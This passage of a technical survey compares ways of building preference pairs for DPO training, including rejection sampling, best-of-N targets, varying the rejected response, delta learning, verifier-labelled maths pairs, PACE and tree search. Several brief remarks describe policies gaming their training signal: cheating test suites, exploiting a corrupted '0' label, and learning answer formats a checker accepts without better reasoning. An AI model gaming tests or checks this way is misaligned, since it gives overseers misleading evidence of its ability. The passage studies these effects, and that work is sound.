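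Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5. A response half a point below the top score passes 37% of the time, and a response two points below passes 2% of the time. With $\beta$ near zero, only the top scorers pass, as in best-of-N selection. With a very large $\beta$, everything passes and the scores have no effect. The right setting depends on how much the developer trusts the scorer. Of the four values tested (0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5), 0.5 did best, even when the ranking model itself scored the results.

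The main experiments trained a 770-million-parameter policy on Reddit TL;DR summaries and on the helpfulness part of Anthropic HH. A language-model judge compared its answers with reference answers. On summaries, the policy won 67.7% of comparisons after DPO on human pairs, 69.0% after DPO on its own unfiltered samples, and 71.9% with RSO. On dialogue, the figures were 24.0%, 39.6% and 41.0%, so most of the gain there came from replacing the human pairs. As in the West-of-N comparison, that replacement changed both the source of the responses and the labeller.

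Liu and colleagues also asked people to pick the best of the three systems' answers. RSO was the clear winner on both tasks, chosen 48% of the time on summaries and 31% on dialogue. On summaries, people chose the policy trained on unfiltered samples 10% of the time and the one trained on human pairs 21% of the time. The language-model judge had ranked those two in the opposite order.

*RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaced the random acceptance step with a threshold. It drew 16 responses per prompt and, of the 120 possible pairs, kept every one whose score gap was large enough. On 300 questions from AlpacaEval, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model won 65.3% of comparisons after DPO on the original Anthropic HH pairs, and 72.5% after DPO on the same number of best-versus-worst pairs from its own samples. The threshold method reached 74.2% with three times as many pairs and 79.7%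 with six times as many.

Each of these figures has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The gain from using the policy's own samples looks real, but the further gain from the threshold may come from the extra data. On a second dataset, a looser threshold increased the number of pairs from 34,000 to 71,000 but lowered the win rate from 74.9% to 67.6%.

### A target for the gap between best and worst

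Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, chose a different target, the one that BOND also aims at: a policy that imitates best-of-N in a single attempt. Let $F(y)$ again be the share of the policy's ordinary responses that score no higher than $y$. When every single response is very unlikely, as with long texts, the earlier formula for the probability that best-of-N returns $y$ becomes approximately

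$$\pi_N(y\mid x) = N\,F(y)^{N-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

A response from this distribution beats one from the starting policy with probability $N/(N+1)$, and the distribution's KL divergence from that policy is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. For N = 8, the win rate is 89% and the divergence is 1.2. Gui and colleagues prove that no policy with the same divergence can beat this win rate by more than about one percentage point. The proof defines a win by the scorer's ranking, so it doesn't guarantee better responses if that ranking is wrong.

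The formula also fixes how strongly the trained policy should separate a best response from a worst one. Its log-probability ratio to the starting policy should be larger for the best response by $(N-1)\big[\log F(y_w) - \log F(y_l)\big]$. For random samples, $F$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever the prompt or scorer, so the average of this quantity depends only on N:

$$T_N = (N-1)\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N-1}\right)$$

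$T_N$ is 1 for N = 2, about 18 for N = 8 and about 298 for N = 64. DPO has no such stopping point on best-versus-worst pairs, because its loss keeps falling as the gap widens, as with a reward model trained on pairs from one batch. BoNBoN training uses a squared loss instead, with $h_\theta$ as in the DPO formula:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l) - T_N\big)^2\Big]$$

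The first term is ordinary supervised training on the best response. The second term penalises a gap that is too wide or too narrow.

Gui and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model with eight samples per prompt. When tuned to reach a similar win rate, DPO nearly doubled the length of responses, while BoNBoN changed it little. The same reward model selected the pairs and judged the results, so the experiment measures how faithfully each method learns the reward model's preferences but does not measure the reward model's errors.

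### When the chosen response becomes less likely too

The supervised term is meant to prevent likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the chosen response falls during training along with that of the rejected one. This happens often in DPO. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 5 and that of the rejected response by 25. The gap widens by 20, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13. Training appears to have gone well, but the policy is now about 150 times less likely to write the chosen response. The lost probability goes to other texts, and nothing in the loss controls which ones. Gui and colleagues found that it tended to go to very long responses.

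This seems paradoxical, because each DPO step is meant to make the chosen response more likely. When Kim and colleagues trained on one pair alone, the chosen response did become more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and unrelated responses barely changed. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, even though it was not in the data. But when they took one step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely.

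Their partial explanation is that the model uses much of the same internal computation for similar texts, so changing the probability of one also changes the probability of the others. Lowering the probability of a rejected response can therefore also lower the probability of chosen responses that resemble it. This may especially affect pairs sampled from a single policy, since a model's answers to the same question often share much of their wording.

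### More samples, weaker training

RSO, RS-DPO and BoNBoN used between 8 and 64 samples per prompt. Xiao and colleagues used up to 400 and tested whether the usual best-versus-worst pairs improve as the number of samples grows.

Xiao and colleagues trained four models. Two were Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B after supervised fine-tuning on chat data, and the other two were the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. Each model answered prompts from UltraFeedback, and a public reward model called ArmoRM scored the answers. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 questions with those of a baseline model. They mostly report the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with best-versus-worst pairs were as follows.

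| Samples per prompt | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 23.8% |
| 2 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 43.0% |
| 400 | 42.0% |

One Llama model did much better with five samples than with two, but increasing the number from five to 400 lowered its length-adjusted win rate by about three points. Its plain win rate fell further, from 47.9% to 42.0%, so the length adjustment did not cause the decline. The Mistral model with supervised fine-tuning also got worse as samples increased up to 200. The instruction-tuned Mistral model improved slightly and then declined, and the other Llama model fluctuated without a clear trend.

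DPO with pairs chosen from 400 samples improved the model less than DPO with pairs chosen from five, but the 400-sample model was still far better than the one without DPO.

### Moving the rejected response

Xiao and colleagues then varied which responses went into the pair. For each prompt, they drew 200 samples and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores. They picked seven responses: the lowest scorer, the highest scorer, and those closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. These form 21 possible pairs, each with the higher scorer as the chosen response. They built one dataset from each type of pair and trained each of the four models on each dataset, which produced 84 policies.

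For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, choosing the response at $\mu + 2\sigma$ and rejecting the one at $\mu - 2\sigma$ gave a win rate of 48.18%, about three points above the usual method with five samples. Narrowing the gap by rejecting the response at $\mu + \sigma$ instead reduced the win rate to 34.63%. None of the 84 policies fell below its starting model.

The highest of 21 noisy results tends to be an overestimate, an effect known as the winner's curse. On 805 questions, a plain win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a three-point lead picked from a grid would be weak evidence on its own. But the same pair was at or near the top for most of the models, and it did well again when Xiao and colleagues repeated part of the grid with 400 samples per prompt.

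| Rejected response | Highest scorer chosen | Response at $\mu + 2\sigma$ chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest scorer | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| $\mu$ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.4% | – |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rejected response should come from $\mu - 2\sigma$, two standard deviations below the average score, but the table supports a looser rule. With the highest scorer as the chosen response, rejecting an average response worked almost as well as rejecting one at $\mu - 2\sigma$. Rejecting the lowest scorer, or one that scored nearly as high as the chosen response, clearly hurt performance.

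They also tried responses at three and four standard deviations from the mean and found that these performed like the lowest and highest scorers. This is unsurprising because, if scores are roughly normal, the lowest of 200 lies about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, so the response closest to $\mu - 3\sigma$ is usually the lowest scorer.

### Why the lowest scorer makes a poor example

The table gives little support to the explanation suggested by the winner's curse, that the chosen response is worse than its score. Replacing the highest-scoring response with the one at $\mu + 2\sigma$ gained less than two points when the rejected response was at $\mu - 2\sigma$, and lost almost three when the rejected response was the lowest-scoring one. If ArmoRM badly overrated the responses it scored highest, the replacement should have helped in both cases. However, the judge could share some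 of ArmoRM's errors, and would then not mark responses down for them.

Scoring errors are harder to rule out among the lowest-scored responses. ArmoRM could give the lowest score to a decent answer, and DPO would then train the policy away from it. Random errors of this kind should make the pairs hard to fit, but the best-versus-worst pairs had the lowest training loss of the six datasets that Xiao and colleagues tracked. Any errors would therefore have to follow a pattern that the policy can learn, such as unfairly low scores for a particular format.

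A simpler possibility is that the lowest-scoring responses are too poor to be useful for training. In a normal distribution, the response at $\mu - 2\sigma$ is roughly the ninth-lowest of 400. A seven-point difference between rejecting the lowest and rejecting the ninth-lowest suggests that the very bottom contains a different kind of text, perhaps answers that break off, repeat themselves or ignore the question. The policy produces such text so rarely that making it rarer hardly affects ordinary answers. The worst of five samples is on average at about the 17th percentile of the policy's output, where its everyday mistakes are. Reading a few hundred of the lowest-scoring responses would show whether this explanation is right, and also reveal good answers that ArmoRM underrated.

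Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the policy with the lowest training loss had a mediocre win rate. A low training loss is weak evidence of overfitting, since a good answer is easy to tell from a broken one. The policy may separate new pairs of this kind just as well, in which case it has learned a real distinction that rarely matters in the test. Measuring the loss on held-out best-versus-worst pairs would show whether the policy has overfitted or learned that distinction.

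They also argue from the gap between the highest and lowest of $n$ normal scores, which grows roughly like $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. They put this gap into the DPO loss, where a large value leaves almost nothing to learn. But the DPO loss does not use ArmoRM's scores. At the start of training, $h_\theta$ is zero for every response, so all pairs begin with the same weight. One can repair the argument by assuming that the policy quickly learns to separate the extreme pairs, after which they contribute little. The argument then becomes another version of the claim that these pairs are too easy.

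Likelihood displacement could make things worse. Xiao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 for both Llama models, so the log-probability gap within a pair has to widen by 200 before its loss falls to 0.13. Lowering the probability of a broken response is an easy way to widen the gap, and it doesn't require raising the probability of the chosen one. Tracking the two probabilities separately during training would test this. On the present evidence, uninformative rejected responses explain the results best, because they account for both the low training loss and the sharp change at the bottom of the score range.

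### The best of all samples and the worst of five

As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues still choose the highest scorer among all $n$ samples, but reject the lowest scorer among only five of them. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for the response at $\mu - 2\sigma$. If scores are normally distributed, it averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but the table suggests that this discrepancy makes little difference.

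With this change, all four models improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, apart from a small drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. With a second reward model, from the Skywork series, performance rose similarly and then levelled off. This is further evidence that the top of the ranking was reliable and that the problem came from the bottom.

The extra samples gave a modest gain but took a lot of computation. Sampling 200 responses for each of UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts means generating 12.8 million responses. At 400 samples, pairing the highest scorer with the response at $\mu - 2\sigma$ scored 49.1%, compared with 45.2% for Xiao and colleagues' five-sample run. An earlier published DPO run with five samples had reached 48.2% on the same base model. On four academic benchmarks covering science questions, common sense, truthfulness and school mathematics, the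 scores with 200 samples were within one point of those with five.

Kim and colleagues also found a small benefit from improving the chosen responses. They replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the policy's own highest-scoring samples, and the resulting model beat one trained on the original pairs in 52.7% of comparisons.

All these rankings rely on automatic judges. AlpacaEval's length adjustment corrects for the judge's known preference for longer responses, but the judge and ArmoRM could both favour other features, such as confident wording or neat formatting. Selecting the best of 200 responses would then strengthen those features, and the judge would give higher scores for them. This risk has some support from the RSO experiment, where a language-model judge and human raters disagreed about whether a policy's own unfiltered samples made better training data for summaries.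 The seven-point drop from using the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference, but the last point or two gained by going beyond 100 samples may not.

### Selecting prompts and pairs by their gaps

A developer can keep only the most useful prompts instead of changing how responses are paired. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) sample five responses to each prompt and use a reward model to estimate, for each pair of responses, the probability $p$ that one beats the other. The prompt's preference variance is the average of $(p - 0.5)^2$ over these pairs. It is zero when all the responses are equally good and can't exceed 0.25.

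One terrible response can give a prompt a large score gap without giving it high preference variance. Suppose the five responses to one prompt score 0, 0, 0, 0 and −10, and those to another score −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The first prompt has the larger maximum gap (10 against 8), but the second has the higher preference variance (0.20 against 0.10) because most of its pairs differ clearly in score.

Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on best-versus-worst pairs from half of the prompts in a dataset. Across two datasets and three reward models, the half with the highest preference variance gave a higher length-controlled win rate than the half with the largest gaps in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. Several of these differences are within the noise, but all six are unlikely to favour the same method by chance. In another test with UltraFeedback's original labels, training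 on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset.

They also prove that a prompt with low preference variance can produce only a small DPO update. That theorem uses the policy's own implied preferences, which are 50–50 for every pair when training begins. The bound is therefore zero at the start, even though DPO on externally labelled pairs does move the policy then. A second theorem adds error terms for the difference between the policy and the reward model, but those terms can be large, so the experiments are a better reason to use the method than the theorems are.

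In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend pairs with small gaps, which seems to contradict Xiao and colleagues. They use a model already trained with DPO to calculate $\beta h_\theta$ for both responses in each pair of an existing preference dataset. They then subtract the rejected response's value from the chosen response's and keep the tenth of the pairs with the lowest differences, which can be negative.

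The two findings are compatible because the gaps have different sources. In Xiao and colleagues' grid, the scorer that measured the gap also supplied the label, so a small gap meant a doubtful label and little contrast between the responses. In the method of Qi and colleagues, the label comes from elsewhere, and a small gap means that an already trained model does not distinguish responses that the label ranks differently. Such pairs can be hard and instructive, but they can also be mislabelled, and the method cannot distinguish the two cases.

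Qi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model by DPO on a tenth of each of four datasets, and their selection method beat a random tenth by only 0.9 to 1.3 points of length-controlled win rate. Comparisons with the full dataset are less informative, despite looking more impressive, because on one dataset even the random tenth beat the full set. For reward models trained on that dataset, accuracy on reasoning questions was lower with the selected tenth (61%) than with a random tenth (63%) or all the data (84%).

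### Pairs without a search

Developers can also create a quality gap without scoring any samples, by taking the chosen response from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) argues that a model can learn from this gap alone, even if both responses are worse than what it could write itself.

In the main experiment, 8-billion-parameter models improved after training on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. In a smaller demonstration, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model learned to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to those of a 1-billion-parameter one. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, rose even though both Llama models were weaker at these problems than the Tülu model.

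Supervised training on the same weak answers can make a model worse, because it pulls the model towards them. Preference training moves the model in the direction from the weaker answer to the stronger one, and the model can become better than both answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proves a version of this for logistic regression, a much simpler model, so the evidence for language models is experimental. OLMo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, uses this approach, with a strong model's response as the chosen one and a weak model's as the rejected one.

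Delta learning avoids much of what went wrong in the search for extreme pairs. It needs only one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, so no scorer's error can grow with N. The rejected response is a typical answer from the weaker model instead of the worst of hundreds. The label will sometimes be wrong because the weaker model occasionally writes the better answer, but selection does not make these mistakes more common.

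Taking the preferred response from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model adds its own bias. The models differ in response length, formatting and common phrases as well as in ability, and these differences recur across the whole dataset with the same label. A policy can therefore learn to imitate the stronger model's style along with its better answers. Choosing two models from the same family should reduce this problem, because their styles are likely to be closer. The responses also come from outside the policy, so this method loses the advantage that led DPO users to sample their own pairs.

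## Pairs from hard maths problems: lucky answers and tree search

In mathematics, a verifier can score responses instead of a reward model. A response that passes and one that fails on the same problem then make a preference pair. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on such pairs in several rounds of DPO, a recipe called DPO-R1.

A verifier that checks only the final answer also passes right answers reached by faulty reasoning. In an example from *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), a reader is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. The model calculates the reading speed as 60 − 90 = −30 pages, drops the minus sign and reaches the right answer, 4 more hours to finish the book. Other passing responses are guesses. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning with GRPO gives a lucky guess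 the same weight as a reasoned answer. DPO on verified pairs does not distinguish them either. In programming, where the verifier is a test suite, a policy can also cheat the tests.

A problem yields a pair only if at least one sample passes and at least one fails. Drawing more samples therefore brings in harder problems, where a response may pass only after many failures. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, argue that these late successes are poor training data because more of them are false positives and training on them moves the policy further from where it started.

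### Why a late success is less trustworthy

Suppose each attempt at a problem is sound with probability $\alpha$, and the verifier passes an unsound attempt with probability $\varepsilon$. Assume also that it passes every sound attempt. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a passing response is a false positive is

$$\Psi = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$ = 5% and the policy solves half its attempts, 2.5% of all attempts are false passes and 50% are sound passes, so about 5% of the passing responses are false. If the policy solves only 5% of its attempts, 4.75% are false passes and 5% are sound, so about 49% of the passing responses are false. If it solves 1%, that share rises to 83%. The verifier is equally reliable in all three cases, but on harder problems sound solutions make up a smaller share of the responses it passes.

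The formula doesn't contain N. On any one problem, the sixteenth sample is as trustworthy as the first, and N matters only because it determines which problems enter the training set. Nobody knows $\alpha$ for a given problem, but a long run of failures suggests that it is low. Rao and colleagues treat every value of $\alpha$ as equally likely beforehand and prove that the expected false-positive probability rises with the number of attempts before the first pass. Under their assumptions, it comes to

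$$\frac{\varepsilon N}{1+\varepsilon N}$$

when the first pass arrives on attempt N. With $\varepsilon$ = 5%, that is 9% on the second attempt, 29% on the eighth and 44% on the sixteenth.

These figures apply only to the hardest problems. A larger N also adds pairs from very easy problems, where the policy needs many samples to produce a failure. The chosen responses in those pairs are mostly sound, so under the same assumptions the share of false positives among all pairs rises only from 9% at N = 2 to 11% at N = 16. It would rise more for a policy that fails most problems.

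### The human check

To test the argument, Rao and colleagues sampled up to eight responses per problem from Qwen3-8B. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a failure, leaving out problems where an early response passed and the failure came late. Three mathematicians with doctorates checked 100 passing responses from each group without knowing which group each came from. Two language models judged 1,000 from each group.

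| Judged to be false positives by | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 responses per group, each human figure has a standard error of about five points. The rise from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is about three times the standard error of the difference. The human figures fit the formula above if $\varepsilon$ is between 16% and 19%, so the rise is about as steep as expected from the argument.

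The language models found between a quarter and a half as many false positives as the mathematicians did. Their figures also roughly doubled from the first group to the last. A developer could therefore use such a judge to find which problems produce more false positives, but not to remove most of the false positives.

Nearly all of these false positives must be right answers with bad reasoning. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that at least 99% of the final answers passed by rule-based maths checkers are correct. They note that a right answer with flawed steps is a false positive only if the developer also wants valid reasoning. The human check does not show whether training on such responses lowers accuracy.

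Hard problems may also produce more flawed solutions for reasons unrelated to selection. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) checked by hand solutions with right answers from four benchmarks and found that faulty steps became more common as the problems got harder. Long solutions have more steps where an error can occur. In the formula, $\varepsilon$ would then rise as $\alpha$ falls, adding to the effect that Rao and colleagues describe.

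The mix of problems limits how much a larger N worsens the training set as a whole. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B produced 3,403 pairs at N = 2 and 10,211 at N = 8. If all the additional pairs came from hard problems, the human figures imply a false-positive share of about 38% at N = 8, compared with 28% at N = 2. The true increase is probably smaller, because some of the additional pairs come from easy problems. Even at N = 2, more than a quarter of the chosen responses would be unsound.

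### The cost of learning a rare response

The second argument of Rao and colleagues applies even to a perfect verifier. Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability $\alpha$ before training and $\eta$ afterwards. The KL divergence between the two policies on that problem is then at least

$$\eta \log\frac{\eta}{\alpha} + (1-\eta)\log\frac{1-\eta}{1-\alpha}$$

This is the divergence when each response is recorded only as right or wrong. Discarding detail can't increase the divergence between two distributions, so the divergence over full texts is at least as large. If the right answer turned up once in N attempts, $\alpha$ is about 1/N, and for large N the bound is close to $\eta \log N$ minus a constant. Raising the success rate to 90% requires a divergence of at least 0.4 for a problem solved once in 2 attempts, 2.2 for one solved once in 16, and 3.4 for one solved once in 64.

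The bound is correct, but it gives only a weak reason to avoid large N. Any method that teaches the policy to solve a problem it usually fails has to shift the policy at least this much, however it finds the solution, so a developer who wants a model to improve on hard problems can't avoid the shift by sampling less.

Rao and colleagues also measured how far Llama policies moved on the benchmark MATH-500. The divergence grew from 0.0031 at N = 2 to 0.0071 at N = 16, but the N = 16 policy had trained on three times as many pairs, which could explain the larger shift even if rare responses played no part.

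### PACE: correcting failed attempts

Rao and colleagues propose an alternative, PACE, which draws just two responses per problem. If both pass, PACE discards the problem. If one passes and one fails, they form an ordinary pair. If both fail, PACE tries to turn one of them into a chosen response.

1. The policy receives the problem, its own wrong attempt and the correct final answer, with instructions to write a correct step-by-step solution.
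2. The verifier checks the new solution's final answer.
3. PACE removes the final answer and has the policy finish the solution from the remaining reasoning. It keeps the solution only if the policy reaches the correct answer again.
4. The corrected solution becomes the chosen response. Of the two wrong attempts, the one the policy was likelier to write becomes the rejected response.

The two solutions in a pair made this way are very similar in content, so the policy should learn from the point where they diverge. Rao and colleagues compared PACE with DPO-R1, for which they paired a passing response with a random failing one. They ran four rounds with 40,000 problems in each. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, with standard deviations over three random seeds.

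| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 17.9 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| DPO-R1, N = 2 | 21.7 ± 0.5 | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 56.7 ± 0.4 |
| DPO-R1, N = 4 | 21.1 ± 0.8 | 57.5 ± 0.4 | 56.5 ± 0.2 |
| DPO-R1, N = 8 | 20.6 ± 0.5 | 57.3 ± 0.4 | 56.9 ± 0.0 |
| DPO-R1, N = 16 | 20.7 ± 0.3 | 57.8 ± 0.3 | 56.9 ± 0.2 |
| PACE | 22.2 ± 0.5 | 57.5 ± 0.3 | 57.6 ± 0.7 |

On Llama, DPO-R1 scored a point lower with 16,241 pairs from N = 16 than with 5,246 pairs from N = 2. With three seeds each, the difference is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. On Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose by 1.1 points over the same range of N, and that result is at least as clear. On Qwen3-8B, the model in the human check, N made almost no difference. The large share of false positives the mathematicians found at 5–8 attempts therefore did no visible harm to the model that produced them.

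PACE beats DPO-R1 with N = 2 by half a point on Llama, which is no more than the standard deviation of either method, and by 0.8 and 0.9 points on the two Qwen models. PACE takes about a fifth to a quarter of the processing time of DPO-R1 with N = 16, mostly because it draws only two samples, and DPO-R1 with N = 2 is at least as fast. In a smaller test on Qwen3-0.6B with its long reasoning mode turned off, accuracy rose steadily from 33.7% at N = 2 to 36.3% at N = 16, while PACE reached 34.1%.

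### What caused the fall on Llama

The fall in accuracy on Llama in the main experiment seems to come from the amount of training rather than the quality of the pairs. When Rao and colleagues trained on 5,000 pairs from each N, accuracy was 21.3% at N = 2 and N = 4, and 21.4% at N = 8 and N = 16. They describe N = 16 as a regression, but these numbers are flat. If false positives had caused the fall, it should have remained in this test, because the pairs from N = 16 would still contain more of them. DPO on three times as many pairs makes three times as many updates, and can lower the probability of good responses as well as bad ones.

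The Llama results also start from an unusually low baseline. The untrained model scored 29.0% on MATH-500 in this experiment, and no method raised it above 36.6%. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the same untrained model at 51.4%. The setup of Rao and colleagues evidently lowered the model's score, perhaps because of the prompt or the answer format. Some of the gain from DPO may come from the model learning to format answers in a way the verifier accepts.

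Selection could strengthen that lesson through false negatives, which the Bayes argument assumes do not occur. Gupta and Joshi report that maths checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers, often because of notation or formatting, and give a rate of 10.4% for one rule-based checker on MATH-500. If the policy always solves a problem and the checker independently rejects one right answer in ten, the problem yields a pair 18% of the time at N = 2 and 81% of the time at N = 16. The rejected response in each of those pairs is correct. Such pairs teach the policy to use the notation that the checker accepts, which raises benchmark scores without improving the mathematics. Checker errors on one problem tend to occur together, so the real rates would differ, but a larger N would still produce more of these pairs.

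### Corrupted labels

Rao and colleagues also changed the reference answer of 20% of the problems to "0". A policy can exploit this error because "0" is easy to guess and matches every corrupted label. The search found a response matching the corrupted label in 28.1% of samples for DPO-R1 with N = 16, 4.3% for DPO-R1 with N = 2, and 4.9% for PACE.

DPO-R1 with N = 2 had the fewest false matches but by far the lowest accuracy. After four rounds it reached 12.7%, compared with 19.1% for DPO-R1 with N = 16 and 20.4% for PACE. N = 16 was ahead of PACE until the last round. Rao and colleagues attribute the low accuracy at N = 2 to a shortage of useful pairs, but the corruption reduced its pairs only from 4,221 to 3,722, a small change for such a large drop in accuracy. They give no error ranges for this experiment.

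Other studies suggest that the model matters as much as the amount of noise. Gupta and Joshi review one in which reinforcement learning with the rewards flipped on 40% of the problems lowered a Qwen model's MATH-500 score by about four points, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. They conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the policy can learn to trigger can stall or reverse it, even when they are rare at first.

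### The bias from showing the model the answer

A policy with access to the correct answer can work backwards from it and write plausible steps that do not establish it. PACE's filter catches some of these solutions, because the policy has to reach the answer again from the steps alone. The filter can't catch a solution that asserts the answer halfway through, since the policy only needs to copy it. *Mining or Synthesis?* acknowledges in one case study that corrected solutions still contain minor logical errors. The human check covered only ordinary samples, so nobody knows whether PACE's chosen responses have fewer false positives than the late successes they replace.

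Rao and colleagues also tested PACE on Llama with one part removed at a time, and the results suggest that the corrected solutions need careful handling. Plain DPO-R1 with N = 2, which uses no corrected solutions, scored 21.7%. PACE scored lower than this both without its filter (21.0%) and without the wrong attempt in the prompt, so that the policy saw only the problem and the answer (18.0%). Supervised training on the corrected solutions alone gave 11.0%, compared with 17.9% for the untrained model. Rao and colleagues conclude that the policy needs the contrast with a wrong attempt, but the result could also mean that the corrected solutions were poor examples to imitate.

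Knowing the answer also changes the style of a solution. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that the more information a model has about the correct answer, the shorter its reasoning becomes and the less uncertainty it expresses. In PACE's corrected pairs, the policy saw the answer when it wrote the chosen responses but not when it wrote the rejected ones. DPO could therefore teach the policy to sound confident and skip the checks it needs when it doesn't know the answer. Comparing length and expressions of doubt between the chosen and rejected responses would show how strong this bias is.

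Research on self-distillation gives further reason for caution. This method trains a model to imitate the predictions it makes when given extra information, such as the answer. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, retested two such methods and found that their gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) found that teachers given the solution raised the accuracy of 4- and 8-billion-parameter students on held-out benchmarks by 6 to 11 points, while teachers given only the problem raised it by 16 to 23. These methods train on the teacher's word probabilities instead of preference pairs, so they provide only indirect evidence about PACE.

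A simulation in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) suggests that guided solutions can also help where sampling finds no correct answer. GRPO solved none of the hard test problems. Training directly on an imperfect reference solution reached only 12.8%, because the policy learned the reference's systematic errors. A method that used the reference as a hint and kept only the verified responses reached 99.5%, with an average of 7.4 guided responses per run. So few were enough because the same hard decisions recurred across problems. Real maths problems overlap less neatly, and a verifier that checks only final answers would accept more bad reasoning.

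### Pairs of single steps from tree search

DPO-R1 and PACE label whole solutions, so a faulty step in a passing solution counts as good. Monte Carlo tree search can label individual steps. The policy proposes several next steps from a partial solution. The search picks one, favouring steps that have worked well or that it has rarely tried, and continues to a final answer. It then updates the record of each step on that path. After many passes, or rollouts, each step has a Q-value that reflects how often solutions that included it succeeded. If a right answer counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, a step with 12 successes in 16 rollouts has an average of 0.5.

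In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024) used these values to make preference pairs for DPO. At each depth of the tree, the step with the highest Q-value was the chosen one, and its lowest-valued sibling, which followed the same earlier steps, was the rejected one. The Q-values also included the policy's own assessment of each step. To allow for wrong labels, Xie and colleagues softened each label according to how often the search had visited the two steps.

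A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 28.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Training on step pairs raised its accuracy to 32.2%, but whole-response pairs made with a similar amount of computation raised it to 32.9%, so the finer labels brought no gain there. When the search could use the correct solutions, the accuracy of the training labels rose from 81.2% to 97.9%, and the model reached 34.7%. Without a reference answer, the model judged its own MATH solutions no better than chance. Label quality therefore mattered more than whether the labels covered steps or whole responses.

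Guan and colleagues used much more search. Their system, rStar-Math, ran at least 16 rollouts on each of 747,000 problems in most of its four rounds. Each step included a short piece of Python code, and the search kept only steps whose code ran without an error. This check removes some nonsensical steps, but code that runs can still contain a mathematical mistake.

For each step, they chose the two candidates with the highest Q-values and the two with the lowest, then paired each high one with each low one to get four pairs. The high-valued steps had to lead to a right final answer and the low-valued ones to a wrong answer. They used these pairs to train a reward model for single steps. They chose pairs because they considered Q-values too imprecise to use as exact scores but usually reliable enough to separate good steps from bad ones.

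To test this choice, they trained a second model to predict the Q-values directly. With the same policy and search, the pairwise model did better on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.3 points. The gain on MATH was 1.2 points, and the largest gain, on the AIME 2024 competition, was one problem out of 30. Pairs therefore seem to be the better use of noisy Q-values, though the gain is small.

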